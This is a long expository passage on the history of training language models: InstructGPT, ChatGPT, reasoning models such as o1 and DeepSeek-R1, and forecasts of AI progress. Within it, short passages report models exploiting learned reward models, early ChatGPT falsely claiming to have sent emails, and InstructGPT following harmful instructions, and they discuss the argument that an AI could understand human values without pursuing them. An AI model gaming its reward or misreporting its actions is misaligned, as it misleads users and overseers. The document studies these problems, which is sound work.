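Labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time when both models had 175 billion parameters. That comparison slightly understates GPT-3's ability, because it works better with a good prompt. Two of the researchers therefore competed to find the best way to introduce a request, each spending an hour on the search. Even when GPT-3 had such a prompt, labelers preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. Labelers who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences. In tasks such as summarizing, where the answer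 should contain only information from the given text, InstructGPT made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

Ouyang and colleagues also tuned GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 datasets, using about a million examples from each. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Researchers had built the public datasets around tasks that a computer can score, such as classification and answering questions. These tasks made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. FLAN and T0 had shown that a model can learn to follow instructions, but the instructions in their datasets differed from those OpenAI's customers typically gave.

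### The cost of tuning

Tuning GPT-3 took far less compute than pretraining it. Ouyang and colleagues measured compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly what OpenAI had used to train GPT-1. Pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days. The first stage of tuning took 4.9, and training the final 175-billion-parameter model took 60, less than 2% of the pretraining compute. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for OpenAI's customers' requests, the company would get more from tuning existing models than from training larger ones.

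After reinforcement learning, the models did worse than GPT-3 on tests of answering questions about a passage (SQuAD and DROP), choosing the right ending for a passage (HellaSwag), and translating French into English. Researchers call such losses from tuning an "alignment tax". A stronger penalty for drift lowered the reward a good deal without fully restoring the scores on SQuAD and DROP.

Mixing some pretraining into the last stage worked better. The model then trained to maximize

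$$\text{reward}-\text{penalty for drift}+\gamma\times\text{log-probability of pretraining text}$$

where γ sets how much the last term counts. GPT-1's developers had also kept next-token prediction as a secondary objective during fine-tuning, and on average it hadn't helped. Here it reduced the losses on all the affected tests without making labelers like the answers less. The tuned model even overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag, though it stayed behind on SQuAD, DROP and translation. The researchers found this remedy by comparing alternatives, and no theory told them how large γ should be.

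### Instructions in French and questions about code

More than 96% of the tuning data was in English, and very little of it concerned programming. Still, InstructGPT could often follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story requests, while InstructGPT wrote the story. When asked what a list in a short program was for, GPT-3 gave four multiple-choice options, and InstructGPT gave an explanation that was nearly right.

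Nobody had planned this, as nothing in the three stages was meant to teach French and labelers generally skipped material outside their expertise. Ouyang and colleagues called the result "exciting" because it suggested that their models could generalize the idea of following instructions. They considered this important because having people supervise a model on every task would cost far too much. However, they chose the examples to illustrate the effect and didn't measure how often it occurred. InstructGPT also sometimes replied in English to requests in other languages, and GPT-3 could do many of the same things with a more careful prompt.

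The result makes sense if the model already had the skills. GPT-3 could write French before tuning, and InstructGPT only had to learn that it should answer requests. John Schulman, who led the work on ChatGPT, later described the same effect to Dwarkesh Patel in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*. He said that an assistant tuned only on English usually behaves well in Spanish too, and that one tuned only on text responds reasonably to images.

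Tuning could also generalize in unwanted ways. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this happened because they had told labelers to reward humility. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories without pointing out that the premise was false.

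### Why so little data was enough

InstructGPT's tuning data, like the earlier summarizers', were far too small to teach the model most of what it could do. A ranking of nine answers contains at most log₂(9!), or about 18.5, bits of information, so the 33,000 rankings contained at most 76 kilobytes. The 13,000 written answers add more, but the total is still tiny compared with GPT-3's pretraining data.

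In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) turned this observation into the hypothesis that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while tuning teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a few good examples should be enough for tuning. To test this, they tuned a 65-billion-parameter model from Meta on 1,000 examples, with no preference data. They took 750 from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves, and adapted the other 50 from an existing collection of instructions.

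Zhou and colleagues then asked crowdworkers to compare LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. The crowdworkers rated LIMA's answer at least as good 65% of the time against DaVinci003, a preference-tuned model from OpenAI, 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Claude and 43% against GPT-4. LIMA also did better than the same base model tuned on 52,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues judged a sample of 50 LIMA answers themselves, and rated half as excellent and six as failures.

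These figures somewhat overstate LIMA's performance because they count ties in its favour. People still preferred GPT-4's answer 57% of the time. Zhou and colleagues had also written 230 of the 300 test prompts. And a small dataset taught style better than it made behaviour reliable. With only 13 training examples of how to treat harmful requests, LIMA responded safely to 6 of 10 prompts with malicious intent.

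Other cases fit the hypothesis. LIMA could hold a conversation without any conversations in its tuning data, and became much better at it after 30 were added. Schulman told Patel that early versions of ChatGPT would claim to have sent an email or called an Uber. Adding about 30 examples of the assistant explaining that it couldn't do such things largely fixed the problem, even for abilities the examples didn't mention. Lin and colleagues got a base model to follow instructions using only a carefully designed prompt, much as Askell and colleagues had done. But *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) points out that such results show that simple methods can go some way towards a well-behaved assistant, not that tuning adds nothing deeper.

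Critics tested the hypothesis on harder tasks. Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Nathan Lambert (2025) pointed out that performance on many tasks keeps improving even after a lot of tuning. They argued that a little tuning should have been enough if the models already had the ability.

The two sides were partly using different meanings of "present". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed a measure that covers both:

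$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\text{length of the shortest program that, given model }\theta,\text{ scores at least }\delta\text{ on task }T$$

The program may contain training examples, changes to some of the model's weights, or just a prompt. If a short program is enough, the model already contains most of the information needed for the task. No general method can find the shortest program, just as none can compute Solomonoff's ideal predictor, but the length of any program that works is an upper limit on the length of the shortest one.

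They tried this on mathematical problems, translation and following instructions, using three open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Programs as small as 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, performed strongly on some of the tasks. But with models that had only been pretrained, reaching the best scores typically took a program of megabytes or even gigabytes. With models that the developers had also tuned, much shorter programs achieved the same performance.

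Pretraining therefore made strong performance possible, as Zhou and colleagues had claimed, but eliciting that performance from a base model could take a lot of information, which supports the critics. Getting a polite and relevant answer to an everyday request takes very little information.

### Did this contradict earlier warnings?

Long before InstructGPT, some researchers warned that people would find it very hard to tell a powerful machine what they want. In a parable from 2007, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a device that brings about any outcome its owner describes. The owner's mother is trapped in a burning building, so the owner wishes for her to be far from it. The building blows up, and the explosion throws her body clear. Adding conditions to the wish doesn't help much, because the list of everything the owner cares about is too long to write down.

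In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that language models had largely solved this problem. Anyone can describe an outcome to GPT-4, ask whether it is acceptable, and get an answer about as sensible as an ordinary person's. GPT-4 can therefore replace the list that nobody could write, and other programs can consult it. Barnett argued that Yudkowsky and his colleagues had treated specifying human values as a large part of the difficulty, and should have become more optimistic when it turned out to be fairly easy. He did not claim that they had expected AI to be too stupid to understand people, and he accepted that making an AI act on human values was a separate problem.

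Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misread the argument. He had always expected a sufficiently capable AI to be able to predict what people want. He thinks the hard part is making the AI pursue it, because an AI can know what people value without having that as its goal. On this reading, the parable is about how much detail a wish must contain, not whether a machine could learn that detail. His colleague Rob Bensinger had written in 2013 that a superintelligent machine might fully understand its makers' wishes and not care about them.

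The replies are convincing about which problem Yudkowsky considered central, and InstructGPT does little to settle it. Its training rewarded answers that labelers liked, which doesn't reveal what a much more capable system would pursue. But Barnett has a point about emphasis. Few readers of the parable would have guessed that 40 contractors could get a machine to do roughly what people ask by writing and ranking answers to tens of thousands of prompts.

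Barnett's evidence also comes mostly from ordinary situations. Gao and colleagues showed that a reward model can judge typical answers well and still fail on the unusual ones that strong optimization finds. A model that judges everyday outcomes sensibly might fail in the same way if a powerful system searched for the outcome the model rated highest.

Ouyang and colleagues claimed only to have tuned InstructGPT to the preferences of a particular group, not to "human values". The labelers were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. OpenAI's researchers wrote the labelers' instructions, and its customers supplied most of the prompts. The model also followed harmful instructions, and when told to be toxic, it was much more toxic than GPT-3.

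### From InstructGPT to ChatGPT

OpenAI called ChatGPT a sibling of InstructGPT and trained it in much the same way. The main difference was that trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data. ChatGPT also had a better base model, from the GPT-3.5 series, which finished training in early 2022 and was good at writing code as well as prose.

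The conversational format was partly a by-product of WebGPT, a system that answered questions by browsing the web. Schulman, whose team built WebGPT, told Patel that people who ask questions usually want to ask follow-up questions too, so the team decided that the next version should hold a conversation. He said the team kept the browsing feature for a while, then gave it less attention because the model could already answer so many questions without it.

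The chat format made the labelers' work easier. The earlier instruction models had the vague task of completing a text helpfully, which confused both the model and the people judging it. But most people have some idea of how a helpful robot should talk, and Schulman thought this gave the chat model a more consistent character and made it better at recognizing its own limits.

A well-informed reader in the summer of 2022 could have expected a preference-tuned chatbot to be useful. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues had suggested using their method for dialogue, and in 2021, Askell and colleagues had written that it should be possible to work towards a general text-based assistant. Eight months before ChatGPT, InstructGPT showed that preference tuning worked on real customers' requests.

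### What its makers expected

OpenAI's staff did not expect the public's response to ChatGPT. Before releasing it, they had already finished training GPT-4, a much more capable model, in August 2022. Schulman told Kara Manke of the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023 that this was why "no one at OpenAI was that excited about ChatGPT." Some 30 or 40 friends and relatives of the staff had tried the chat model and liked it, but none of them raved about it.

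Greg Brockman gave a similar account in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026). He called it "my prediction error" that he had not foreseen how much people would love GPT-3.5. He explained that whenever OpenAI has a new model, its staff notice only the flaws of the old one. He also remembered about 200 testers, whom OpenAI had to pay to use the product. Schulman gave a different number, though they may have been thinking of different groups. Brockman said that anyone who looked closely could have seen some signs of enthusiasm.

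According to Brockman, OpenAI launched ChatGPT mainly to test the computer systems that deliver answers to users before it released GPT-4 the following March. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT reached a million users within five days. Brockman recalled that every system that could break did, and that the login page was a major bottleneck for a time.

Like Radford's recollection of GPT-1, these are memories of having been wrong, which makes them somewhat easier to believe than most. The overloaded systems also support them, since OpenAI would presumably have prepared its systems better if it had expected millions of users. Brockman's other recollection, that it was "very obvious" from the first conversation that GPT-4 would change the world, deserves more caution, because the model's later success could have led him to remember being more certain than he was.

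Schulman gave Manke several reasons for ChatGPT's success. It was easier to use than earlier models of similar quality, and it made things up slightly less often, perhaps just rarely enough to be useful. People also showed one another what they had done with it. This sharing may explain why the trials were so misleading, because a few dozen friends or 200 paid testers can't reproduce what happens when millions of people exchange ideas.

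Schulman told Patel that outsiders could have come "decently close" to ChatGPT by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 if they had had access to it, though they would have needed several rounds of human corrections to the model's answers. He has also said that a small team could have built something similar by 2018 or 2019. OpenAI had released another preference-tuned model shortly before ChatGPT, and Schulman thought that it too would have come fairly close if someone had put a chat window on it. That model was better than ChatGPT at poetry but less accurate about facts and about its own limits. Much of the surprise was therefore about what happened when anyone could talk to such a model for free, and less of it was about what the model could do.

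### Google and Meta

Google had been building chatbots for longer. It presented Meena, a model trained on social media conversations, in January 2020, and the much larger LaMDA in 2021. Schulman saw them as base models specialized in chat, designed more for fun, such as playing a character, than for practical help with tasks like coding. According to Bai and colleagues, LaMDA's developers asked people to rate single answers instead of comparing them, and trained the model on the ratings without reinforcement learning. By the spring of 2022, three companies had tuned large dialogue or instruction models on human judgements, and Google's work did not depend on OpenAI's staff.

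By November 2022, Google had let only limited groups of the public try its chatbot, LaMDA. Its researchers had the transformer, a 137-billion-parameter model and FLAN's method for teaching it to follow instructions, so the delay in opening the chatbot to everyone had more to do with the company's judgement of the risks and the demand than with missing technology.

Meta's experience with Galactica gave some support to that caution. On 15 November 2022, Meta published Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers, with a website where anyone could ask it for a summary or an encyclopedia article. Scientists soon posted confident, well-formatted nonsense it had written, and Meta took the demonstration down after three days. Unlike ChatGPT, Galactica had no preference tuning, and Meta had presented it as a tool for science, where invented facts do particular harm. But ChatGPT invented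 facts too, and someone who had watched Galactica fail could reasonably have expected OpenAI's "research preview" two weeks later to fail as well.

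## Reinforcement learning for reasoning, 2024 to 2026

After ChatGPT, everyone in the field knew that pretraining and tuning worked. The next major stage is therefore a test of whether people who understood the earlier stages could predict what came next. In this stage, developers use reinforcement learning to train a model on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. This produced "reasoning models", which write out pages of working before they answer.

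### How the training works

The model makes several attempts at a problem, each with working and a final answer. A program compares the answer with the known one, or runs the model's code on test cases, and gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, without grading the working. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls these "verifiable rewards". Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.

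The Chinese company DeepSeek uses a version that compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. If attempt i earns the reward rᵢ, its score is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean of the group's rewards}}{\text{standard deviation of the group's rewards}}$$

If 4 of 16 attempts are right, each right attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, it scores +3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem, so the method needs a model that already succeeds sometimes.

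In preference tuning, the reward comes from a network that predicts what people would like, and Gao and colleagues had shown that strong optimization exploits its errors. When DeepSeek trained a model against a learned reward for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests. A program that checks a numerical answer is much harder to exploit, so training can continue for longer, but no such program can check whether a poem is good.

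Reinforcement learning for reasoning is also closer to pretraining than it looks. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* shows that, when the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, a suitable form of reinforcement learning amounts to ordinary next-token training on the model's own successful attempts.

### Forerunners in 2022 and 2023

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, January 2022) put eight problems with worked solutions into a prompt, and the model then wrote out its own working for a new problem. With this prompt, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM set a record on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. The prompt helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Replacing the working with a row of dots or putting it after the answer gave no benefit, so the model seemed to be using the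 steps it wrote.

Two months later, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned this into a training loop in *STaR*. They had a model with 6 billion parameters write out its reasoning for many questions, kept the reasoning that led to right answers, fine-tuned the original model on it, and repeated the process. On a test of common sense, the resulting model scored 72.5%, while a fine-tuned model 30 times as large scored 73.0%. They pointed out that their loop approximates a standard form of reinforcement learning.

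In November 2022, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues came very close to the later method in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They rewarded a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model only for correct final answers, and the only human solutions it saw were five worked examples in the prompt. Its error rate on GSM8K fell from 41.5% to 23.5%.

OpenAI's researchers were meanwhile studying rewards for each step of a solution. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label 800,000 steps as right, wrong or unclear, and trained a reward model on the labels. The model then chose the best of many solutions written by a version of GPT-4, and its choices were correct for 78% of a set of competition problems. Its choices were correct for 72.9% of questions from recent science and mathematics exams, compared with 63.8% for a reward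 model trained only on final answers. The researchers did not use these rewards to train GPT-4 itself, but in May 2023 they called doing so "a natural next step".

A month later Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told *Wired* that the company's upcoming model, Gemini, would combine the language abilities of large models with strengths of systems like AlphaGo. AlphaGo had beaten the best human Go players using reinforcement learning and a search through possible moves.

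### Reasons for doubt

The same papers gave good reasons to expect little. Zelikman and colleagues found that their loop stopped improving once the model failed to solve any new problems. They got around this by showing the model the right answer and asking for reasoning that led to it, but this works only for problems whose answers are already known.

Rewarding a model for correct final answers can also reinforce bad reasoning. Uesato and colleagues found mistakes in the working behind about 20% of their rewarded model's correct answers, compared with 11% for a model trained to imitate human solutions. The rewarded model also got slightly more final answers wrong than the imitation-trained model, whose error rate was 22.3%. A reader in 2022 could reasonably have concluded that the method saved some labelling but had little other benefit.

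Long solutions seemed fragile too. Lightman and colleagues noted that one logical error can derail a whole solution. The chance of getting every step right shrinks as the number of steps grows, the same effect that came up in the dispute over emergent abilities. This reasoning depends on the model never noticing its mistakes, which was a fair description of most models then.

### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI released an early version of o1 on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributed the model's abilities to large-scale reinforcement learning on its chain of thought. The model ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions, and its score on the AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American school students, would have placed it among the top 500 students in the country.

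OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, and outsiders proposed several theories of how it worked, some involving elaborate search. But the general approach was familiar to specialists. In *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"* (van Doorn, Topaz and Rute, 2024), an online discussion among people who work on automated theorem proving, Jason Rute wrote on the day of the release that the approach was "very reminiscent" of what already worked in their field.

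### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek published its reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, along with the weights and an account of the training. The peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Nature* that September. In its most informative experiment, the team trained a model called R1-Zero without instruction tuning or preference tuning, because they suspected that human solutions would limit what the model tried.

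DeepSeek's researchers started from a base model with 671 billion parameters. They prompted it to write its reasoning and then its answer, between markers, without suggesting any way of solving problems. The reward had two equal parts, one for a correct answer and one for using the markers. According to the longer account in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems per training step, for 10,400 steps. Renting the chips for this would have cost about $202,000, not counting the cost of training the base model.

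| Model | Score on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% |
| R1-Zero at the start of training | 15.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (same base model, conventionally tuned) | 39.2% |
| R1-Zero at the end of training | 77.9% |
| o1 (December 2024 version) | 79.2% |
| R1 | 79.8% |

DeepSeek removed known test questions from its training data but admitted that paraphrases could have remained. The 2025 exam did not exist when DeepSeek trained R1, but the model still solved 75% of the problems, compared with 80% for o1.

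Guo and colleagues had hoped that R1-Zero would find its own ways of reasoning, but some of its behaviour surprised them. Its answers grew to thousands of tokens, although nothing in the reward favoured length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. Midway through one algebra problem, the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back to the beginning. The researchers called this an aha moment for themselves as well. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that they toned down such descriptions of the model as human-like after peer review.

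The word "wait" became frequent only after about step 8,000. At step 8,200 the team doubled the maximum length of an attempt, and scores and answer lengths both jumped. Some of the late change may have come from the higher limit. A model that rechecks its work can recover from a mistake that would otherwise ruin a long solution.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English in one solution. To make R1, DeepSeek added a few thousand readable examples, a reward for keeping to one language, and a final training round that included preference rewards. The language reward slightly lowered performance, but people preferred the results.

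DeepSeek also described what had failed. Its first attempts, with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, did not really improve results on the AIME, because the longer answers were just repetitive. Rewarding single steps was difficult because steps were hard to define and to check, and the model learned to exploit the reward model. A search like AlphaGo's did not scale up, because a text can continue in far more ways than a chess game.

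DeepSeek repeated the R1-Zero experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model released a month before o1, to check whether R1-Zero had picked up its reasoning from o1. This was possible because the web pages in R1-Zero's pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, while the conventionally tuned version scored 7.9%, so copying is unlikely to explain the whole effect. The result also suggests that the earlier small models failed because they lacked mathematical training as well as size.

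### How much the field had foreseen

The general direction was no surprise. Zelikman and colleagues had described the training loop in 2022, Uesato and colleagues had described the reward, and OpenAI's researchers had named the next step more than a year before o1. Sequoia Capital's podcast page *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* says that combining language models with AlphaGo-style learning had been "a holy grail" for many laboratories. The page was written with knowledge of o1, so it is weaker evidence than the papers and the Hassabis interview, but it is consistent with them.

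Few people had expected the method that worked to be so simple. Lightman and colleagues had focused on labelling individual reasoning steps, and Hassabis had pointed to AlphaGo's techniques. DeepSeek tried both ideas and dropped them in favour of checking the final answer, which in 2022 had looked cheaper but slightly worse.

None of the forerunners predicted when the method would start to work well, or how good the base model would have to be. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues listed a GSM8K error rate of 89.3% for the STaR loop with its 6-billion-parameter model, and 23.5% for much the same procedure with their own 70-billion-parameter model. The difference might have suggested a trend, but with only two models it was a poor basis for prediction.

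DeepSeek knew that o1 existed, so R1 was not an independent discovery. But DeepSeek had published its reinforcement learning algorithm early in 2024, months before o1, and another Chinese company, Moonshot, released a similar reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, in the same month as R1. So at least three companies were close to the method at about the same time.

### Forecasting the returns

The first large study of whether this training has scaling laws came a year after o1. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of graphics-chip time, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. They measured its success rate on 1,000 mathematics problems that they had kept out of training, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

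$$R=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

C is the compute used so far, R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Power-law fits were less reliable, presumably in part because a success rate can't exceed 100%.

They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of one run and closely predicted the next 50,000. This doubling is a much smaller extrapolation than the 10,000-fold one for GPT-4's loss, and it can be easy because the success rate may change little. For example, with the ceiling of 0.61 they found for their best method and made-up values of R₀ = 0.2, B = 1 and C_mid = 10,000 hours, the success rate is 0.54 at 50,000 hours and 0.57 at 100,000, so predicting no change would be off by only three percentage points.

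The curves were more useful for choosing between methods, because some that looked better early in training had lower ceilings. Calculating the network's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Several popular adjustments changed only how fast the model approached its ceiling, and no theory had predicted which details would matter.

A year later, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the S-curve with a simpler law in which each doubling of compute adds the same gain. Both fitted the measured range almost perfectly, but their long-run predictions are completely different. Forecasts were reliable up to about twice the measured compute in mathematics, but less reliable in coding and planning. The noisy rewards that made such runs hard to predict in TEA LEAVES remain a problem.

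### New abilities or old ones?

The base model behind R1-Zero started with an average score of 15.6%, which doesn't show whether training added new abilities. If the model had a 15.6% chance of solving each problem, 16 attempts would produce at least one right answer 93% of the time, and training would only have to make it do reliably what it could already do occasionally. But if it always solved a few problems and never the rest, training must have added the ability to solve others.

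Several findings favour the first reading. In *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026), a small model solved 58 of 100 school problems in a single attempt. When it made four further attempts at each problem, at least one was right for 79 of them. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that models trained by reinforcement learning solved more problems on the first attempt than their base models did, but that the base models solved more with enough attempts.

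*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites work showing that base models already check their answers and backtrack, and that reasoning models mainly learn when to do so. It also describes an experiment in which starting the answer with a short cue, such as "Alright", recovered much of the gain from training. Training also provides little feedback. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts, and each right-or-wrong verdict conveys at most one bit, so the verdicts total at most 670 kilobytes.

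But repeated training can turn a very rare success into a dependable skill. Zelikman and colleagues' model at first solved fewer than 1% of two-digit additions, even with worked examples in the prompt. After 16 rounds it solved 89.5% of sums with up to five digits, though the hints described earlier helped. In their 2025 ProRL study, Liu and colleagues found that after long training, a model solved some puzzles that its base model never solved in any number of attempts tested. Simple voting doesn't match the gains from training either. Taking GPT-4o's most common answer from 64 attempts raised its AIME score only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

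Part of the dispute is over what it means for a model to have an ability. A base model that would find a proof once in a billion attempts has the ability only in a sense that has no practical use. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* describes the contribution in its subtitle as "A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make", which is a sensible middle position. A long solution can depend on a few choices, and a model that makes them well can solve problems that the base model could not solve in practice. The evidence so far suggests that reinforcement learning mostly builds on skills from pretraining, and that longer training can combine them into new skills.

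### The method in late 2026

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems is now a standard stage of training, and it has spread well beyond mathematics. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 resolved 49.2% of the real software problems in the SWE-bench Verified test, not much more than the 42.0% resolved by the conventionally tuned DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek explained that checking such work took too long for large-scale training, and expected later versions to improve. Kaliaperumal reports that Claude Opus 5 reached 97% on the test in July 2026, though better base models and tools also contributed to the increase. Claude Opus 5 also got full marks on the problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad.

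Models are harder to train this way on writing and other tasks without a clear right answer. For such tasks, DeepSeek's researchers relied on human examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, because longer training against a learned reward taught the model to exploit that reward. They described scaling up the method without a reliable way to check answers as an open problem.

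## Forecasts made in advance, and how they turned out

Most of the evidence of foresight so far comes from researchers writing about their own work. Other people made broader forecasts. Some argued that more computing power would bring most of the progress in AI, and others named things that language models would never learn. From 2021 on, forecasters also gave probabilities for particular test scores, often with money at stake.

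### Bets on scale

In March 2019, a month after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, published *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay that many people now read as a prediction of large language models. Sutton (2019) argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use a great deal of computation had repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. His main examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Building in knowledge helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and a more general method overtook it as computers got cheaper. Sutton thought that search and learning were the two kinds of method that could keep improving with more computation.

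Sutton did not mention language models or give any dates or scores. His argument gave a good reason to bet on compute, but no reason to use it for predicting text rather than, say, for programs that learn by playing against themselves. He also wanted AI systems that "discover like we can" and do not "contain what we have discovered", which sounds almost like a criticism of models trained on human writing. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), Patel describes Sutton, whom he had interviewed the year before, as unconvinced by language models.

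Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Patel about a document he had written years earlier called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". As he recalled, he argued in it that clever new methods matter much less than seven other things: raw compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two conditions that keep the calculations numerically stable. The document wasn't specific to language models, since researchers were also scaling up programs for robots and games.

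Outsiders know this document from Amodei's later descriptions, which leave its date unclear. He dates it to 2017 but also says that GPT-1 had just come out, and GPT-1 was released in June 2018. He told Patel that when he first saw the scaling results in 2019, he thought of it as a 50/50 bet. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, he said that he and his colleagues recognized the scaling laws in 2019 and 2020. A commentator in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* doesn't think he has rewritten history, and his group's 2016 work on speech recognition makes it plausible that he believed in scale early. But he believed in compute in general and still saw only even odds in 2019, which is much less than predicting ChatGPT.

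The pseudonymous writer Gwern made the most explicit argument about language models in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), shortly after GPT-3. Gwern argued that once researchers have a design that scales, they can "simply train ever larger NNs" (neural networks), and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as the easiest way to predict varied data. Gwern also argued that the last small reductions in loss matter most, because reasoning, like the addition problems discussed earlier, barely affects the average loss.

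Before GPT-3, Gwern had suspected that the gains were levelling off and that going beyond 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify. The essay's list of questions includes whether anyone had predicted quantitatively that this would happen where it did, and Gwern answered, "Not that I know of." Gwern also wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73, but the first number is in bits and the second in nats. In nats, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the loss fell by only about a quarter.

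Gwern also quotes OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever as saying in the summer of 2019, "Give it the compute, give it the data, and it will do amazing things." Sutskever didn't specify a task, so no result could have refuted the prediction. The 2017 post he co-wrote on the sentiment unit is better evidence of foresight because it was about networks that predict what comes next.

Gwern lists Sutskever and Amodei among the few who expected something like this, along with Jürgen Schmidhuber, Shane Legg and the robotics researcher Hans Moravec. In 1998, Moravec predicted that computers costing about $1,000 would rival the human brain in the 2020s, and he thought AI research would have to wait for affordable machines. Capable models did arrive in the 2020s, but partly because laboratories paid for expensive computing instead of waiting for prices to fall. Gwern estimates that training GPT-3 cost about $5 million.

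Such a list is easy to compile afterwards. Suppose 200 people each make a bold forecast about a different technology, and each forecast has a 2% chance of coming true. The chance that at least one is right is 98%, and people will remember whoever made it. Gwern's other predictions had mixed results. In 2020, Gwern thought GPT-3 was unlikely to start an arms race. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern (2022) predicted six months before ChatGPT that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. Gwern later called this the most important mistake in the forecast. The same post correctly suggested that AI might be close to a sudden improvement in mathematics.

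### What the sceptics predicted

Some sceptics predicted that language models would fail at a particular task. Few of the optimists had named a task, so the sceptics' predictions were much easier to refute.

In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), the psychologist Gary Marcus listed ten limits of neural networks, among them that they needed too much data, transferred poorly to new tasks, struggled with open-ended inference, and gave answers that nobody could fully trust. He concluded that deep learning would need help from other techniques, such as programs that manipulate symbols, to reach general intelligence. He set no deadline. His claim about transfer looked weaker within months, when OpenAI adapted one pretrained network, GPT-1, to a dozen datasets.

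Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis were more specific in *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020). They gave GPT-3 short stories to finish. In one, a thirsty person with a cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 wrote that the person drank it and died. Marcus and Davis thought more data would make such text more fluent but not make the system trustworthy. Later models finish stories like this sensibly, so GPT-3's mistakes were a poor guide to what the method could learn.

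Marcus also underestimated progress in mathematics. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to forecast it, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy" (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of open problems. Marcus's objection about trust has held up better, since language models still invent facts. It is harder to judge whether deep learning needed help from other techniques. Reasoning models learn from programs that check their answers, but the part that reasons is still a neural network. Marcus hadn't specified how much outside help would prove him right.

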